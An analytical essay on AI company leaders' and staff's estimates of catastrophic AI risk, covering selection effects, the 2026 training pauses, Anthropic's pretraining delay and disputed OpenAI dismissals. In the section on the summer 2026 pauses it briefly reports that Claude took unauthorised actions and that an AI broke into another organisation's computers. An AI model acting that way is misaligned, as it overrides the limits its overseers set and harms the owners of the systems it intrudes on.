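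The closest available estimate for capabilities staff is still the 5% median among industry researchers in the 2023 survey, few of whom worked on frontier AI. The share with low estimates may well have fallen since then, since many senior developers signed the July statement, but those who have spoken publicly are too unrepresentative to show by how much.

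## What the heads of AI companies say about the risk

Several heads of AI companies have talked about catastrophe for years, but few have given a probability, and the probabilities they have given are not all for the same event.

Journalists usually report that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the risk at 10–25%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes him as estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". This estimate includes catastrophes from which civilisation could recover, so his estimate for extinction or permanent disempowerment alone could be below 10%. In September 2025 he told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which is even vaguer.

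Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in an October 2025 interview that his p(doom) was above zero and big enough to take seriously, but gave no figure. His latest statement, written with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026). It describes the danger as people losing control over their own future, and also gives no probability.

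| Leader | Event described | Latest figure or wording | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | Catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | 10–25% | Wording in Scher and colleagues; 25% in September 2025 |
| Elon Musk (xAI) | "p(doom)", undefined | Around 20% | Scribner, September 2026 |
| Yann LeCun (AMI Labs) | "p(doom)", undefined | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"; below 0.01% in April 2024 | Scribner, September 2026 |
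| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | People losing control of the future | No number; above zero | OpenAI, November 2026; interview, October 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) | "p(doom)", undefined | No number; above zero and worth careful research | Podcast interview, February 2024 |
| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | New safety concerns from superintelligence | No number | Open letter, July 2025 |
| Arthur Mensch (Mistral) | None; does not believe in AGI | No number | New York Times interview, April 2024 |
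| Eddie Wu (Alibaba) | None; expects AI to surpass humans | No number | Conference speech, September 2025 |
| Liang Wenfeng (DeepSeek) | None; aims to build AGI | No number | Chinese press interview, July 2024 |
| Yang Zhilin (Moonshot) | None known | No number | None known |

The last three rows are the least certain. Lists of p(doom) estimates mostly draw on English-language interviews, so a Chinese founder could have given a figure that few people abroad noticed.

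### Leaders with a substantial estimate

Only three of the ten company heads have given a usable number. Two of them, Amodei and Musk, put the risk at 10% or more, which makes them risk-tolerant builders, though the reservation about what Amodei's figure covers still applies. LeCun is the only clear low-estimate builder, and his company, AMI Labs, is working on a different kind of AI from the language models that now lead the field.

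The other seven have stated no estimate, but Altman and Hassabis don't sound as if they think the risk is tiny. In 2023 both of them, and Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman has also called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", as Scher and colleagues note. Growiec and Prettner attributed an estimate of about 10–25% to the head of OpenAI, but Altman's own answer in 2025 does not support that figure. His words are hard to reconcile with an estimate near zero, but they are as consistent with 3% as with 20%.

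If Altman and Hassabis do see a substantial risk, the first group includes the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Even without them, it includes the head of one of the two companies that Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) calls the leading AI labs. LeCun, and perhaps Mensch, give low estimates, but neither runs any of these four companies. Low estimates may explain why many engineers are willing to build frontier AI, but they explain little about why the people in charge are.

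A chief executive's estimate also doesn't represent everyone at the company. Benjamin Mann, another co-founder of Anthropic, gave a range of 0–10% in July 2025, which barely overlaps with Amodei's. Altman and Brockman agree that handing control to AI would be a "terrible idea" but differ on the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

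### Why they build anyway

Amodei has explained his reasons at the greatest length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits "or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

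In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers and governments can change the probability of catastrophe, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks that with the right choices they can make the risks "very small".

This is compatible with an estimate of 10–25%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful development carries a 1% risk and careless development a 40% risk. Someone who thought carelessness was 23% likely would put the overall risk at 10%, and someone who thought it was 62% likely would put it at 25%. In both estimates, nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that people choose badly. Someone who reasons this way can take a high estimate as a reason to join in, if joining improves other people's choices.

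Amodei thinks Anthropic influences other companies through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do, he writes, other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this approach works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

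Competition for staff and customers could plausibly lead a company to adopt safety practices that require little effort, since they might attract a few good recruits. It is less likely to lead a company to adopt a practice that would shorten its commercial lead by months. Amodei himself now asks governments to help set the pace of development, which suggests that he doesn't expect this competition to do it.

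Scher and colleagues report that Musk takes part in AI development because he believes superintelligence would arrive even without him. American officials make the same argument about countries. Axios reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." These arguments depend on what rivals would do if someone else stopped, and the heads of the leading Chinese developers have said almost nothing that indicates what they would do. They might be indifferent to the danger, or as worried as Amodei and continuing because the Americans are.

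Altman and Brockman write that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in the most capable systems. They also present human control of the future as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

LeCun has less need to justify building AI, since he expects people to keep it under control as it gradually improves. Zuckerberg, Wu and Liang have mostly talked about what the technology could achieve. That is a reason to build it, but it doesn't show whether they have weighed a serious risk and accepted it or don't see one.

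### What would make them stop

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He also writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Altman and Brockman say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

Neither statement gives a probability of catastrophe above which development would stop. Amodei's condition is also weaker than it may sound, because a person could think a catastrophe 90% likely and still believe that building AI safely is possible. If his published range is sincere, he is already going ahead while believing that the event he described is at least 10% likely. Nothing he has written indicates whether he would go ahead at 40%.

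Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reads Amodei as believing that slower development within the United States might be enough, and questions that belief. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, the group concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations, and resume only if they failed because China was determined to race. If Lifland's reading is right, he and Amodei disagree more about how long it takes to make AI safe than about whether it is dangerous.

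### Reasons to overstate and understate the risk

Chief executives could exaggerate the danger as marketing, and many people read Hubinger's warning that way. Warnings can also give a company influence over regulation, and strict rules may burden small competitors more than large ones. Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype, "doomerism" and trying to capture its regulators.

Some of the warnings are too old for company promotion to fully explain them. Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in February 2015, several months before OpenAI existed. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, long before he had a company of his own. But people can keep repeating a sincere belief because it has become useful.

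The wish to influence regulation is harder to assess, because companies don't always support in private what they recommend in public. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what the companies say. According to Axios, he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company that opposes a particular audit law may still believe AI is dangerous, but such lobbying suggests it will give up only so much for that belief.

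Leaders also have reasons to play the danger down. Investors may not want to hear that a company's main product could cause a catastrophe, and a public warning could make it harder to argue in court that nobody foresaw a later harm. Amodei has a further reason, unrelated to money. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", and someone who thinks pessimism makes disaster more likely will hesitate to publish a very high estimate of the risk.

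Voicing concern about AI is probably less politically risky for American executives now than it was in the summer of 2026. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that when Amodei called for slower development in September, Altman and Musk quickly backed him, Hassabis did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. By November, Amodei could cite a White House accord that recommended steps similar to his proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies.

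Company heads therefore have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risk, and which incentive is stronger depends on the audience and the date. Someone who publicly gives a figure of 20% might privately believe 5% or 40%. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence, although they too can have more than one motive.

### The pauses of summer 2026

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) reported that Altman called the Hugging Face breach in July the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In August, OpenAI paused some other work after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down.

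On 1 September Anthropic disclosed that it had slowed some development and testing after its model, Claude, took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave its pretraining researchers safeguard and security work, and stopped product teams from developing new features. If the slowdown had already begun when Anthropic said it had no need to slow down, its public statement made the company sound less worried than it was.

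Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the pauses were "a good first step". He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and thought serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

These pauses took engineering time and delayed products, so they are stronger evidence of what leaders believe than a signature on a statement. They are still weak evidence about whether leaders believe AI could cause human extinction. A company whose AI has broken into someone else's computers has ordinary commercial reasons to fix its security, and its leaders would probably do so even if they thought the risk of extinction was zero.

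### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's decision in November to postpone pretraining of its next model is more informative, because Amodei said it was not a response to any particular incident. The company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It now waits 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

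Amodei calls the delay substantial because American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory.

The AI Futures Project tried to estimate how much time these measures would gain. Its model compares the dates at which AI reaches certain abilities with and without each measure.

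| Measure | Median delay to dangerous milestones |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days, for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60–90-day wait, Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months for AI research; 3.5–5 months for white-collar work |

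The pretraining delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Waiting before using each new AI model slows the process by which AI speeds up its own development, and the effects add up if the company repeats the wait. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay and stresses that the estimates for the 60–90-day wait are very uncertain. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, so the estimates of two and four weeks assume a commitment it has not made.

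The small effect does not show that Amodei is insincere, since a company could make a real sacrifice that achieved little. How much we can learn about someone's beliefs from an action depends on what they gave up to take it, not on how much it helped.

The cost to Anthropic was probably moderate, though. Its current models stayed on sale, and better security for its model weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) also protects its most valuable property. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. ABC News gives no reason for the rise, which may be unrelated to the delay, but there is no sign that the delay put investors off.

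In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. The company went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. It announced the training delay 11 days later, when doing so could no longer reduce the proceeds. Postponing the listing would have been a far more expensive way to show concern, although Amodei could reply that a company without money cannot influence how others build AI.

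Other evidence also fits a leader who is worried but determined to stay ahead. In the weeks before the delay, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, and the six-week delay was 6% to 12% as long as that.

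The delay suggests a belief that the risk is well above one in a million, but it does little to confirm the figure of 10–25%, since someone who put the risk at 2% might also have delayed. Amodei does not appear to have published a new estimate since the summer, when he became convinced that AI was advancing "drastically faster".

### Proposals that depend on rivals

Many of the leaders' proposals would take effect only if competitors joined in. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a worldwide mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, but made any pause conditional on other frontier developers stopping too. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the company reasoned that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted that the call was genuine. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns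 AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, he said he thought Amodei "wants to keep going full speed ahead".

The six-week delay is some evidence against Giansiracusa's suspicion, because Anthropic did not wait for anyone else. But the suspicion is hard to rule out for conditional proposals in general. A leader who is worried and afraid of losing the race would offer to slow down if others did, and so would one who isn't worried and expects the others to refuse.

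OpenAI's proposal of 30 November raises the same difficulty. Altman and Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

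They favoured perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed it the week before (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, and what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI argues that shared rules would stop cautious companies from being left behind, and says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That pause is better evidence of concern than the proposal, because companies give up almost nothing by supporting the idea until they agree on a first limit. A chief executive who put the risk at 1%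 could endorse it as easily as one who put it at 20%.

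## Who joins frontier development, who leaves, and how beliefs change on the job

The people who build frontier AI wanted the job, were hired, and have not yet left, so they are not a random sample of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey of published researchers, 42% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes below 5%. The share of such low estimates will be different inside the companies if wanting the job, being hired or staying depends on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Part of this process is self-selection, in which people choose whether to join, stay or leave. Companies also choose whom to hire, promote and dismiss.

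### How joining rates change the mix

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 researchers have low estimates of catastrophic risk. If 10% of them and 5% of the other 600 join a frontier company, the company gets 40 people with low estimates and 30 others. People with low estimates are then 57% of the new hires, although they are only 40% of researchers. If the rates are reversed, 20 people with low estimates and 60 others join, and the share is 25%.

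In general, if *f* is the share of researchers with low estimates, *a* is the rate at which they join and *b* is the rate for everyone else, the share of low estimates among joiners is

*fa* / (*fa* + (1 − *f*)*b*)

Only the ratio of *a* to *b* matters, so joining rates of 2% and 1% produce the same mix as 10% and 5%. The odds of a low estimate among joiners equal the odds among all researchers multiplied by *a*/*b*, so in the first example they rise from 2:3 to 4:3. Staying and promotion follow the same rule, so modest differences can add up. The rates below are invented.

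| Step | Rate for people with low estimates | Rate for everyone else | Share of low estimates afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All researchers | – | – | 40% |
| Joining | 10% | 5% | 57% |
| Staying five years | 80% | 60% | 64% |
| Promotion to a senior post | 15% | 10% | 73% |

The formula also implies that a frontier company attracting mostly worried people would still employ many people with low estimates. Starting from the survey's 42%, the share of joiners with low estimates would fall below 5% only if everyone else were about 14 times as likely to join.

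People can also move between the two groups by changing their beliefs, without anyone joining or leaving the company. If a share *d* of the people with low estimates become more worried, and a share *c* of the others become less worried, the new share with low estimates is *f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)*c*. If a quarter of the 57% raised their estimates above the cut-off after joining and nobody moved the other way, the share would fall to 43%. Anyone who then surveyed the staff would think the company had hired a nearly typical group of researchers. The equal medians for industry and academia in the 2023 survey could hide a similar shift.

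### Selection on belief and selection on tolerance

A person may also join because they accept more risk than others do, whatever their estimate of it. Suppose that half of 400 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and half put it at 20%. In each half, 100 people would accept a risk of up to 5% and 100 would accept up to 25%. If people join when their estimate is below the most they would accept, everyone joins except the 100 who put the risk at 20% but would accept only 5%.

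Among the 300 who join, the share with low estimates has risen from half to two thirds, and the share who would accept a 25% risk has risen by the same amount. All of those who join with high estimates would accept that risk, compared with only half of those with low estimates.

Now suppose an alarming incident convinces all 300 that the risk is 20%. The 100 people with low thresholds leave and the other 200 stay. The remaining staff are far more worried than the company's staff were before, but all of them are willing to build at that level of risk. A rise in concern among employees is therefore poor evidence that they are about to stop building.

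This rule is too simple for people who join to make AI safer, since a high estimate of the risk can be their reason for joining. Their choice depends on how much they think their presence would reduce the risk. Amodei, for example, argues that Anthropic improves how other companies behave.

### Who joins

People who go into AI research differ from the public most clearly in how much good they expect from AI. O'Donovan and colleagues compared the researchers they surveyed with a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. About 9% of the researchers and 28% of the public thought the risks outweigh the benefits.

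Luye Bao's survey of AI scientists found that 21% were simply positive about AI, compared with 4% of the public. But the scientists were also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits (41% compared with 21%). People who expect large benefits will usually accept more risk to get them, so this pattern is better explained by the field selecting people who tolerate more risk than by it selecting people who think the risk is low. Some of the difference between scientists and the public could equally come from what people learn after they enter the field.

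Frontier companies then recruit from this group, but someone who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason, apart from pay, to join a company that exists to build it. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that 29% of researchers in the London survey favoured developing AI as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Enthusiasm for speed and worry about extinction were both more common among those who considered AGI inevitable, so a company that hires mostly people with that view will get more of both, and fewer people who dismiss the subject. This could also be why the company researchers in Field's interviews expected faster change than the academics did.

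O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence comes closer to measuring attitudes to risk. In it, 77% of respondents prioritized designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. If the 23% were three times as likely as the rest to join a company that pursues AGI, they would make up 47% of its recruits. They would not necessarily be more tolerant of danger, since a researcher who sees no danger would also prefer to pursue AGI directly.

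Some people join frontier AI companies because they are worried about catastrophic risk. 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, has recommended some jobs at these companies to people who want to reduce the risks from AI, especially jobs in safety and security. It has also warned that some work there could do harm by speeding up AI development. Advice like this should reduce the share of recruits who think the risk is low, but the people who follow it mostly join safety teams, which are much smaller than the teams that make AI more capable.

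Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who later lost their jobs at OpenAI, for example, had all worked on the dangers of AI for years before the company hired them. They describe how they came to OpenAI in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak wrote a doctoral thesis on aligning language models and then worked at Anthropic. Wang led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misaligned AI.

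### Who founds the companies

People who were worried about AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2015, a few months after publicly warning about superintelligence, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman, Musk and several others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit that would develop AI to benefit humanity and would not need to make money.

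Amodei and other senior staff left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021 to found Anthropic. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), Anthropic has long presented itself as more responsible and safety-minded than the other leading companies. Amodei has said that the founders shared the belief that more computing power would keep improving the models, and that scale would not be enough without work on safety. He has also called it unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. Disagreement over who should lead the work, and how, may have mattered as much as any disagreement over how large the risk was.

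This history counts against the idea that only people who see little danger build frontier AI, but selection on risk tolerance would also produce it. Worried people who tolerate little risk do not found AI companies. They might campaign for regulation, do safety research at a university or take up another subject. The worried people who do found AI companies think that building AI themselves is better than leaving it to others. Each new company also makes it easier for the next founder to argue that somebody will build the technology anyway. Google's lead helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

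Much of the research on founders' attitudes to risk concerns ordinary businesses. In the 1980s Arnold Cooper and colleagues asked 2,994 new business owners in the United States about their chances of success. Of these owners, 81% put their own chances at seven in ten or better, and a third put them at ten in ten, but only 39% gave businesses like theirs a chance of seven in ten or better. The owners may not have especially liked risk, since they believed they faced less of it than other people did.

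An AI founder could reason in the same way and think that AI is dangerous in a rival's hands but much less so in their own. They would look risk-tolerant to outsiders, but might think the risk from their own project is quite low. The comparison is limited, however, because a shopkeeper mostly risks their own savings, and willingness to do that is weak evidence of willingness to risk other people's lives.

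### Who leaves

If worried people leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, low estimates of catastrophic risk become more common among those who remain. The best-known departures have been of worried people. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) names Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever among the insiders who had already raised the alarm. They had jointly led OpenAI's team for controlling AI much smarter than people, and both left in May 2024.

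Leike wrote when he left OpenAI that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever's exit is weaker evidence of concern about safety, because he wrote at the time that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI.

Both stayed in frontier development. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, and Sutskever co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and his co-founders had also gone from one frontier developer to another. Such moves don't change the overall share of low estimates among capable builders, but if the people who move are more worried than average, that share rises at their old company and falls at their new one. Korbak moved in the other direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI.

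Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, had also worked at OpenAI and criticised both companies. In his resignation thread, he addressed why people who think AI could kill everyone still build it. He wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first despite the risk. His description of OpenAI resembles selection for low concern, while his description of Anthropic fits selection for risk tolerance.

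This is one former employee's impression, and people can fail to internalise a danger without giving it a low probability. There is also evidence of widespread concern at OpenAI. Korbak and his co-signers report that 394 of its employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, about a third of all signatures. Coxon could still be right about many of the employees who did not sign.

Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. But Hubinger has stayed at the company and said it is "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

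The two seem to agree about the danger but made opposite choices. They may accept different levels of risk, or the difference may come from their jobs. Coxon worked on making AI more capable, so by leaving he stopped adding to the danger, whereas Hubinger leads alignment research and would stop contributing to safety if he left. Coxon is also optimistic about coordination. He thinks the Hugging Face attack made agreements between American companies more feasible, and that rushing to solve alignment would require "extraordinary confidence" that no better course exists. Someone with the same estimate of the danger who thought the race was unavoidable could reasonably stay.

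Public resignations probably affect the mix of beliefs much less than their publicity suggests. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people. But if half of a company's 1,000 researchers have low risk estimates and 20 of the worried half resign, the share with low estimates rises only from 50% to 51%. People who leave because AI bored them, or because they came to think it was overhyped, rarely announce it, so there is no comparable list of unconcerned people who left. Showing that departures raise the share of low estimates would require leaving rates for both groups, which perhaps only the companies can collect.

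### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Korbak, Wang and Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story of 9 October, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

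Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said the reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said talking to METR was his job.

In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while it was under way, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them as they stood. By their account, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, in discussion with board members and top executives, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They say Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to end her access once she no longer needed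 it. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, they write, she told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking information to the press about new AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end or restrict its work with outside auditors. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies the allegations and says it has not abandoned its commitment to safety.

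Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers might have broken a rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly because of the subject they were discussing with outsiders. The investigation's findings would help settle this, but OpenAI has not explained them publicly.

The three dismissals barely change the share of low risk estimates at OpenAI, where 394 people signed a warning about AI, but the reaction of the remaining staff could matter more. Korbak and colleagues say the dismissals have made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. If so, employees who are worried about AI may be more likely to leave and worried outsiders less likely to apply, which would raise the share of low estimates. Other worried employees might stay and keep quiet, which would make the staff look less worried than they are.

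### Who rises

Promotion could raise or lower the share of senior staff who are concerned about catastrophic risk. Some employees describe a culture that celebrates new models more than caution, which would favour people who think the risk is low or are more willing to accept it. But several chief scientists signed the July statement, so at least some people who are concerned about the danger hold top jobs.

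When people joined may matter as much as promotion. In 2016 building AGI was an eccentric ambition, and people who joined a company to do it probably had strong views about the good or harm it would do. By 2026 a talented engineer could join for the pay, the prestige or the interesting work without thinking much about extinction. If the early recruits now hold many senior posts, leaders would be more worried than the average employee even if promotion had nothing to do with beliefs. The share of staff who give low estimates of the risk would also tend to rise as the companies grew. This is a guess, but a company could check it by comparing the estimates of staff hired in different years.

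### Whether closeness makes people less certain

Beliefs can also change after someone joins. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has followed the physicists searching for gravitational waves since 1972, holds that in science "distance lends enchantment". In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), he explains that the further people are from the real work, the more decisively perfect or wrong it looks to them. Outsiders can therefore be more certain than insiders, who know how much the work depends on skill and interpretation.

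If this applies to AI, people inside the companies should give fewer extreme estimates, whether very low or very high. An engineer who has watched a model do something nobody on the team can explain should hesitate to put the risk at either 0% or 99%. Estimates below 1% would become rarer among insiders, but the share below 10% might not change, since someone who moves from 0.1% to 4% is still below 10%.

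Donald MacKenzie, who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argues in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that the people least uncertain about a technology are those at a middle distance from it. They are loyal to the technology or the institution but do not produce the knowledge themselves. The people who produce the knowledge are fairly uncertain, and people alienated from the technology or committed to a rival one are the most uncertain. At an AI company, the middle group might include a sales manager, or an engineer who builds products on a model that another team trained. If MacKenzie's pattern holds there, very low estimates of catastrophic risk would be most common among staff one step away from the research.

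Myanna Lahsen tested the diagram on climate modelling by interviewing and observing modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contribute to a single model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at identifying their own models' shortcomings. Both difficulties apply to AI, where large teams build each frontier model. An outside evaluator who spends weeks trying to make a model misbehave may know more about its failures than someone who wrote part of the training code.

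O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports "distance lends enchantment", because researchers' hopes and fears were broader and more complex than the public debate suggests. But a group can hold varied views even if each member is certain. The comparison between sectors also does little to support the claim. Company researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much, while similar shares in every sector thought that most people do not understand AI's risks. Neither answer suggests that company researchers are less certain than academics.

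### Whether pay and status make people discount the danger

People often suspect that insiders persuade themselves that AI is safe, because someone who earns a high salary from building it and owns shares whose value depends on it would like the danger to be small. This would be *motivated reasoning*, the tendency to reach the conclusion one would prefer, often by examining unwelcome arguments more critically than welcome ones. People usually do this without noticing, so it does not require dishonesty. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake.

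Good experimental evidence for the effect comes from outside AI. In the 1990s Linda Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, with one playing the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Both read the same evidence and guessed what a real judge had awarded, and they could earn a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the plaintiff guessed higher than those playing the defendant. When students learned their role only after reading the evidence, the gap was much smaller, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 28% to 6%.

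If AI employees react in the same way, it matters whether they considered the risk before or after taking the job. Most safety researchers studied the arguments beforehand. Many engineers probably first think seriously about them when they already have a salary and colleagues to lose. Motivated reasoning would then lower risk estimates mainly among the people who make AI more capable, and widen the gap between their estimates and those of the safety teams.

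An employee who wants to stay can also go on believing that the risk is 20% but raise the level of risk at which they would leave, by deciding that their presence helps or that the responsibility belongs to someone else. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour" in which scientists are responsible for research and society for how people use it. However, two thirds of their respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should bear responsibility for the systems' real-world effects. Coxon asked researchers at the companies whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". That argument may be correct, but it is convenient to believe either way. It gives people a reason to keep building without changing their estimate, so a survey that asks only for probabilities would miss it.

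The desire for status may even encourage worry in some places. At a company whose chief executive publishes long essays about the danger, an engineer who thinks the risk is 0.1% may keep quiet about it. That engineer and a worried colleague still have the same financial reason to stay.

To separate these effects from selection, researchers would need to question the same people before they join a company and again after a few years there. If their risk estimates mostly fell, motivated reasoning would be the likelier explanation, especially if the estimates fell most among people with the most shares. If estimates moved away from both 0% and 99%, Collins's account would fit better. If hardly anyone's answer changed, any difference between insiders and other researchers would have to come from who joined and who left.

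## From the spread of beliefs to the number of willing builders

An actor is willing to build when the probability it assigns to catastrophe is below its decision threshold. If *N* actors are capable of building and a share *w* of them are willing, there are *N* × *w* willing builders. For example, if 30% of ten capable organisations were willing, there would be three willing builders.

### Where a decision threshold comes from

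Suppose someone is choosing between building a system now and a world in which nobody ever builds it. Call the gain from success *G* and the loss from catastrophe *L*. If the probability of catastrophe is *p*, building is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, which is the same as

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as success would be good has a threshold of 10%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

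Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gets a far higher figure by counting only the years of life of people alive today. It assumes they have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence could raise this to about 1,400 by curing ageing. The gain is 1,360 years and the loss is 40, so launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the threshold would be 33%. Someone who also cares about future generations could think extinction would be a million times as bad as success would be good, which would make their threshold one in a million.

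The 97% also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the risk, it is often better to wait, though usually for less than ten years.

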